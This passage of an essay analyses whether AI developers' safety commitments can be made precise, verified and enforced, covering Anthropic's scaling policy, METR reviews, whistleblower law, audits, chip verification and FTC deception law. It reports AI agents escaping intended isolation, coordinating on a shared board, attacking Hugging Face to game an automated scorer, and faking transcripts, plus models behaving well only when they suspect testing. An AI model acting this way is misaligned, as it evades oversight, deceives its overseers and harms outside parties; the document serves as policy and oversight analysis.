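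People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and customs fill the gaps. Suppose a bakery pays a driver for every cake delivered by noon. The contract doesn't mention rain, but the driver knows not to leave a wedding cake on a wet doorstep, and a judge would agree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. The designers can't put everything they care about into the formula, and a system that maximises its score may well neglect what they left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can connect incomplete instructions with the surrounding laws and norms, as people do.

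A safety framework has gaps for the same reasons, and a developer in a hurry can exploit them by aiming for the test score the framework mentions and neglecting the danger that score is meant to measure. If "precisely" means "completely", the third premise is true, but it would also be true of leases and employment contracts, which courts enforce every day. AI commitments are unusual because there are few customs that everyone accepts and often no judge.

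### One word, four rules

Some moral words can have several precise meanings that conflict, so having a judge fill the gaps is not enough. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan, and rejects everyone the model flags. In Group A, 50% of applicants would default, and in Group B, 20% would. In both groups, 80% of the people the model flags would default (its precision), and it misses 20% of the defaulters. The model treats the groups equally on those two measures, but it wrongly flags 20% of the applicants in Group A who would repay and only 5% of those in Group B.

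These figures follow from an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. Let *p* be the share of a group who would default, *v* the precision and *m* the miss rate. Among *N* applicants, *pN* would default, and the model correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would have repaid gives the false-alarm rate *f*:

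*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group B. Precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from *p*.

A promise to "be fair" could then require any of the following:

| What should be equal | Group A | Group B | Does the lender comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rejected people who would have defaulted | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | Yes |
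| Share of defaulters who get a loan | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | Yes |
| Share of reliable people whom the lender rejects | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | No |
| Share of all applicants whom the lender rejects | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | No |

The lender can't fix this by trying harder to be fair in every sense. If it cuts Group A's false alarm rate to 5% and keeps precision at 80%, the identity gives a miss rate of 80%, so the lender would lend to 400 of the group's 500 defaulters. Rejecting another 120 reliable people in Group B would equalize the false alarm rates at 20%, but it wouldn't help anyone in Group A. Only a perfect predictor or equal default rates would remove the conflict.

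Nobody could prove that this lender had broken a promise to be fair, because it could point to whichever row of the table it satisfied. If it had promised to satisfy one particular row, anyone with its records could check the promise with simple arithmetic. But people still have to choose between several precise rules, however well those rules are drafted. The choice depends on whether they care more about the reliable applicants whom the lender turns away or about what a rejection means.

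### When tests can't settle the answer

People largely agree on what they want to prevent with biological weapons, and the definitions have become quite detailed. The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

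Footnotes make the higher threshold more exact. The people using the model might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. The experts it replaces number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, and the baseline is a world in which the best available AI dates from 2023. These details settle many disputes about what the threshold means, but they don't include a way to find out whether a model has crossed it.

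Anthropic calls the resulting difficulty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either, because passing a quiz doesn't mean a model can help someone through months of laboratory work. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

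This problem persists. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

An outsider who disagreed would find it very hard to prove a breach. They would need access to the model without its filters, and would have to show that it lets a team do something the same team couldn't have done with the AI of 2023. No one can responsibly settle the question by letting a team build the weapon, and the company has already admitted that it isn't sure of the answer.

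But a drafter can decide who loses when the evidence is ambiguous. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold. If the company couldn't make that case, it had to apply the safeguards. That duty led to the ASL-3 protections of May 2025. An outside judge can enforce such a promise without deciding whether the model is dangerous, because the judge only has to decide whether the developer has shown that it isn't. However, some harmless models will carry expensive safeguards, and legitimate biologists will have some of their questions blocked.

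### "Double the rate of progress"

Anthropic has struggled to define its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI and so could bring every other danger sooner. In February 2026 the company admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version, based on the work of an entry-level researcher, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It replaced that version with a threshold based on compressing two years of progress into one year. Readers then pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI's overall abilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant overall abilities.

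Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic could cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose developers use three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined 9-fold increase. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

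The April clarification made a large difference. If computing power still only triples in the example, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years. Researchers must work more than three times as fast to achieve this in one year, since they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would at first require researchers to work about four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up is now perhaps tenfold. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and still fall far short of doubling progress.

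In November 2026 several people tried to apply the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had spent months studying research at Anthropic with unusually deep access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an "early warning threshold".

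Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Soon afterwards, on 10 November, it told them that it had done so, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this second statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

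So the main assessors disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the line, but within days they broadly agreed that it had done so or was about to. This is more agreement than we would expect from the third premise, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they all depended on Anthropic's data and Cotra relied on METR's report.

Proving a breach would have been harder. The range of 1.3 to 3 includes 2, so anyone who had to prove that progress had doubled, or that it hadn't, would probably have failed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

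### Counting computing power

Legislators have preferred a quantity that engineers can count. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations.

Engineers can estimate the number of operations used to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Two accountants with the training records would almost always agree on whether a model had crossed either threshold.

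A regulator that can demand those records could prove that a developer had passed the threshold without meeting its duties. The public usually couldn't, because many developers keep the size of their models secret. Outsiders can still make a rough estimate from the number of chips a developer used and how long it ran them.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The last of these models would be as dangerous as the original but fall well below California's line. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, or improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. A small model that specialises in biology may worry a regulator more than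 a large one that writes advertisements.

These faults are serious in a test of whether a model is dangerous, but tolerable in a test of who must submit to closer examination. The European law also supplements its threshold, which is easy to apply in ordinary cases, with a standard for exceptions. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk.

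### An argument instead of a number

Anthropic responded to ambiguous tests by no longer specifying safeguards for future levels of ability, because it had found fixed lists "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. At the lower biological threshold, for example, a developer should argue that neither using the model nor stealing it would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer chooses its evidence, and someone else judges whether that evidence is good enough.

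Engineers call such an argument a safety case. British regulators have required them from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which are adequate. It recommends this for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow its own recommendations if its rivals don't.

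An early trial suggests that outsiders can judge these arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey about how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that the argument didn't adequately support the conclusion. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

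METR rejected the argument without finding the model dangerous. A regulator with the same power could require better evidence from a developer before a release, while it was still unclear whether the model was dangerous. A fixed threshold doesn't allow this, because a model is either above it or below it. METR's criticism also had some effect without legal force, since METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response.

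### Precedents and deadlines

Judgements like METR's can gradually make a vague standard more precise, as court rulings did for "restraint of trade". After enough cases, a lawyer can often predict the verdict even though the wording of the law hasn't changed. Similarly, once a reviewer has publicly rejected an argument for counting missing answers as "no", the next developer to count them that way has no excuse.

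AI developers give precedents little time to accumulate. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a ruling on April's wording may be of little use in July. Some of its revisions resemble rulings themselves. In the July version, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross its research threshold even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because such a trend might continue instead of speeding up. The decision is reasonable, but the company was ruling on its own case. In the same version it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

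Exact rules work well for procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Anyone can recognise that as a breach, whatever they believe about the dangers of AI. The same review found a different kind of failure. The policy had required tests with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area the tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic said that existing methods couldn't predict such margins confidently. An exact number doesn't help if nobody can measure it reliably. The company extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold requirement.

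Its current procedural promises are mostly easy to check. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and share the full text with at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside reviewer must examine whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. A developer could keep all of these promises while its models became steadily more dangerous, so exact procedures need to be paired with a standard of safety. The procedures are still worth having because they ensure that whoever judges whether the standard is met receives a report on time.

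### Who interprets the words

Much then depends on the judge, who may be too close to the company. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of how it assessed the risk of misaligned AI, or to redact any part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. But a reviewer that works by invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and readers can't know what a review would have found if the company never commissioned it.

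Anthropic's policy requires the company to commission a full outside review when a report covers a model above the research threshold and withholds information that matters for judging the risk. The company's own leaders or trustees decide whether a report meets that description. For required reviews, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, must approve the choice of reviewers. The trust can also request a review of any other report, though the company may keep that review private.

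Developers can also get around exact rules. They can train a model to just below a computing limit, prepare it for a known test, or change the rule itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to modify the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that technically falls short of a threshold. He calls such rules "serious but not literal", and would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when that seems silly, because a company in a hurry will find reasons why a particular crossing shouldn't count. He notes, for instance, that Anthropic's revised threshold for new biological weapons covers only whether AI can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other routes to the same weapons.

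Anthropic's conduct in November partly contradicts his prediction. It declared that it had met the research threshold as worded in July, and it still listed that version as current on 2 December. But it had narrowed the definition only four months before the declaration, and meeting the threshold no longer obliged it to pause.

A developer that interprets its own vaguely worded promises can excuse almost anything. Under Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund describe this as a company "grading its own homework". The policy's wording isn't much vaguer than the standards courts apply to negligent doctors or unsafe machinery. An independent body with the power to reject inadequate arguments could enforce much of the policy as written,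 provided the developer had to prove its case and couldn't change the text during the review.

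## Checking whether a commitment is kept

A judge who can reject a developer's safety argument still has to find out what the developer did. The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that breaches go undetected or unpunished, and a breach must be detected before anyone can punish it. Some breaches are much easier to detect than others.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
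|---|---|---|
| To publish a risk report every six months | Whether the report came out, and when | Whether it is complete |
| To test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it | The release date and whatever results the developer publishes | How hard the testers tried, and which results the developer left out |
| To stop a training run, or keep a model out of internal use, until safeguards are ready | Almost nothing | Whether the run continued, and who used the model |

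Anyone who knows when a report is due can tell if it is missing. A skipped test is harder to catch, because a developer can run a weak test and publish the reassuring result. The last row is the most worrying, since a model can do damage before anyone outside the company knows it exists. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove most of July's attack on Hugging Face.

Breaches that are harder to detect need larger penalties to deter them, but combining several weak methods of detection can reduce the penalty needed. Suppose a hidden breach is worth $100 million to a company, and anyone who finds it is certain to win in court. If only a reviewer is looking, and would find it 20% of the time, the company must stand to lose more than $500 million to be deterred. If an employee would also reveal it 25% of the time, the chance of discovery rises to 40% (1 − 0.8 × 0.75), and a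 loss just above $250 million is enough. This assumes that the two methods fail independently. Reviewers and employees are likely to miss the same breaches if the company can hide the same records from its reviewers and most of its staff.

### What companies report about themselves

The cheapest source of information is the company, which pays for its own reports and decides most of what goes into them. It knows more than any outsider, but it can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably behind it. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and informed the public the next day.

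California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the law didn't require OpenAI to report this attack. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so a dishonest report has legal consequences if somebody can show that it is dishonest.

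### Review by invitation

An outside reviewer can check a company's account of itself. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers conducting a full review should have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and understand how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so the company shouldn't choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar firms. The policy also bans financial interests and close personal ties for both reviewers and their superiors.

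Between them, the reviewers see every section of the risk report. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must hold back to protect its legal rights. The reviewers can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, and they comment on whether the cuts in the public version are reasonable. However, the policy promises them only the report and some answers to their questions, not access to the models or the company's records. Without that access, they would struggle to detect false claims of fact in the report, though they could still identify bad arguments.

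The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and decided what to do about the risks. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board sees the report, and calls the arrangement an experiment.

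METR has done most of the reviews so far. It published its review of the research section of Anthropic's February report on 8 May. It had also sent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and he or she found several new vulnerabilities. Unlike reading a report, this kind of testing can show that a safeguard doesn't do what the company believes it does.

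METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial with wider access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out as they work, and gave METR private information about how they monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but that they couldn't have made such an operation very hard to shut down.

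The companies had no right to approve that report, but each could strike out its own non-public information. Each could also withdraw at any point before approving what METR might disclose, and METR wouldn't tell anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

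Models in recent evaluations have voiced suspicion that they were being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass an evaluation even if its behavior in ordinary use breaks the developer's commitment.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to work in isolation, found a way to share a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how an automated scorer would mark their hacking test so that they could fool it.

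OpenAI set the terms. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. They couldn't look into whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. They also couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI said it had closed off to its own researchers too. OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR stated that the report notes any deletion that was important to its conclusions.

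The investigators had some means of checking what OpenAI gave them. They started with about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents had thought and done, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that its evidence might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but a company that wanted to hide an agent would have had to remove it consistently from both.

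Most transcripts were far too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that accounted for the other 5% of the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that its analysing agents were lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The attacking agents had also faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot.

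METR took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. When *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that nobody in any other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR next time. METR acknowledged part of this. The risk that a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its investigators' decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions.

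The inquiry provides good evidence of what the agents did but almost none of whether OpenAI kept its safety promises, because the safeguards were outside its scope. Shortly before it agreed to the inquiry, METR had urged companies to keep logs of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The lawsuits that followed the attack could reveal more, since a court can order a company to hand over documents it would not volunteer.

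### Employees who speak up

Employees see things that companies don't show to reviewers. Insiders told reporters that OpenAI's superintelligence team had never received the computing power it was promised, which no outsider could have discovered from published documents. The burden of such disclosures falls mostly on the person who speaks up rather than on the public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of shares by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws, which protected people who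 reported illegal conduct, didn't cover many of the dangers they feared because those dangers weren't yet illegal.

If employees are free to criticise a company, a lack of complaints is some evidence that it is keeping its word. Non-disparagement agreements can hide individual breaches, and they also leave employees' silence with little value as evidence. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Any employee who sees its unredacted risk reports could also notice a misleading cut in the public version. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

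SB 53 now gives Californian employees some protection. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, and any employee may report a violation to the authorities. Employees can therefore report a broken promise safely, at least on paper. Those responsible for handling critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Developers may not use contracts to stop them, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each report. If such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

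The law has large gaps. LawAI notes that it leaves out contractors, who do much of the work of attacking and testing models, and doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and an employee can rarely estimate that in advance. Companies with revenues above $500 million face a fine of at most $10,000 for retaliating, though an employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

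A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. Sayidali and colleagues support the bill and were still urging Congress to act in August 2026. They also describe how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and almost nobody outside the company can tell who is right.

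### Paid auditors and trade secrets

Critics of auditing say that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), some factories were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

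The objection holds for audits in which the company picks and pays the auditor, but it isn't a reason to give up on audits. The AI industry has adopted only part of the remedy. METR is funded by donations rather than company fees, but companies still choose whether to let it in. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR hadn't meant to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. Legally requiring companies to admit an auditor would fix more than changing who pays. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking the Senate to require independent audits. The White House accord of the same month also provides for audits, but they are voluntary.

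Companies object that inspectors could leak their secrets. These include how a leading model was trained, which rivals would value highly, and how it is guarded, which would help a thief. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes one approach to preventing leaks. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Accountants, tax inspectors and nuclear regulators also routinely handle valuable secrets.

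This reply is convincing for a small number of trusted inspectors, but weaker if the inspector works for a rival government. It also doesn't address the risk that a company will call embarrassing facts secret. Someone other than the company therefore needs to see what it has removed, as Anthropic's reviewers are supposed to do.

### Counting chips

States that agreed to limit AI would have to check on each other without a common government and pay for the checking themselves. Hardware is the easiest place to start. Only a few companies can make the advanced chips that large training runs need, so an international body could keep a register of who owns them, visit declared data centres and compare serial numbers. Big data centres are also hard to hide from satellites and use a lot of electricity. Most of this could begin with existing technology. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest designer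 of AI chips, said it had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in.

But a register doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
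3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the recorded training, to check that it really produces weights with those fingerprints.

A fingerprint that fits no declared run would show that the chip had been doing something else. Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all of them. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, which excludes smuggled chips in undeclared buildings.

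This second kind of checking is far from ready. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies had not yet been built or tested against determined cheats.

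### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but the West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

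So a government can break an uninspected ban on an enormous scale for well over a decade. A whistleblower eventually exposed this violation, but inspectors might not have done so sooner, because a laboratory can grow a weapon from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Uninspected promises aren't necessarily worthless, though, since the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

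Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, fund an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants, and inspectors visit both. Plant operators can cover sensitive equipment during a visit, so the chemical industry has been inspected for decades without losing its secrets. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the roughly 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons.

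The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, yet the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none had done so by 2025. Inspections also weren't the only reason countries destroyed their declared weapons, because many armies had decided the weapons weren't worth the trouble of keeping.

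A large training run is easier to inspect than a biological weapons laboratory, because it needs many thousands of chips and as much power as a town. A finished model is much harder to track. Its weights fit on a few disks, and the same chips can run a harmless or a dangerous model. Inspectors will probably be able to find undeclared data centres long before they can tell what a declared one is being used for. Until they can tell, checking a promise about training or internal use will depend on whether the developer lets outsiders in or its employees talk.

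## Legal penalties for breaking a commitment

Finding a breach deters developers only if they then face consequences for it. The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that they usually won't, and no general law obliges companies to keep their promises to the public. But a company that advertises a promise it isn't keeping may be deceiving its customers, which is illegal, and some newer laws require AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

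### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. Under a policy statement it issued in 1983, it has to show three things to prove deception:

1. The company said, left out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It would have misled customers who were behaving reasonably.
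3. It was material, meaning likely to affect what customers did, such as whether they bought the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims are material, and generally presumes the same of safety claims.

The agency used this power to make privacy pledges enforceable when few American laws required companies to have a privacy policy. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of passing on members' personal details after promising not to do so without permission. GeoCities settled and accepted a binding order, but paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, from a company that breaks an earlier order. Facebook settled a complaint about broken privacy promises in 2011, again without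 a fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for violating the resulting order.

One of these cases limited a company's ability to change a promise after making it. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, had promised not to rent out its customers' details. It rented them out anyway, then changed its privacy policy to permit this and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2004 the FTC called the retroactive change an unfair practice. Gateway had to give up its earnings from the rentals, which were less than $5,000.

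A safety pledge is harder to enforce in this way. Gateway's customers had handed over their details relying on a promise, and the company still held those details when it changed the terms. Nobody gave Anthropic anything comparable in return for its promise to pause, so the company could drop the promise for the future without changing the terms of a past exchange. To act on OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research, the FTC would have to show that the promise was misleading when OpenAI made or repeated it, and that it mattered to people deciding whether to subscribe to ChatGPT, few of whom had probably heard of it.

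Statements about what a company is already doing are easier to challenge in court. If a developer says that it tests dangerous models in sealed environments under constant supervision, that claim is either true or false when it is made. Vague statements are safer for the company, because courts tend to dismiss claims such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning boasting that no sensible customer relies on.

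The FTC is now investigating AI developers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord. In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). It asked about security incidents and safeguards. It also requested marketing materials, which it would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

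Investors may have a stronger claim than customers, because American securities law penalises companies for misleading investors about anything material. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and people who buy shares in such an offering can sue over a material falsehood in the filing without proving that the company intended it. A promise that Anthropic repeats in the filing therefore carries more legal risk than the same promise in a blog post. Companies respond to this risk by adding warnings that they may not keep their promises.

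### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

Under deception law, someone has to show that a promise misled people. California's SB 53 doesn't require such proof. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, violates the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, even if no customer ever read it.

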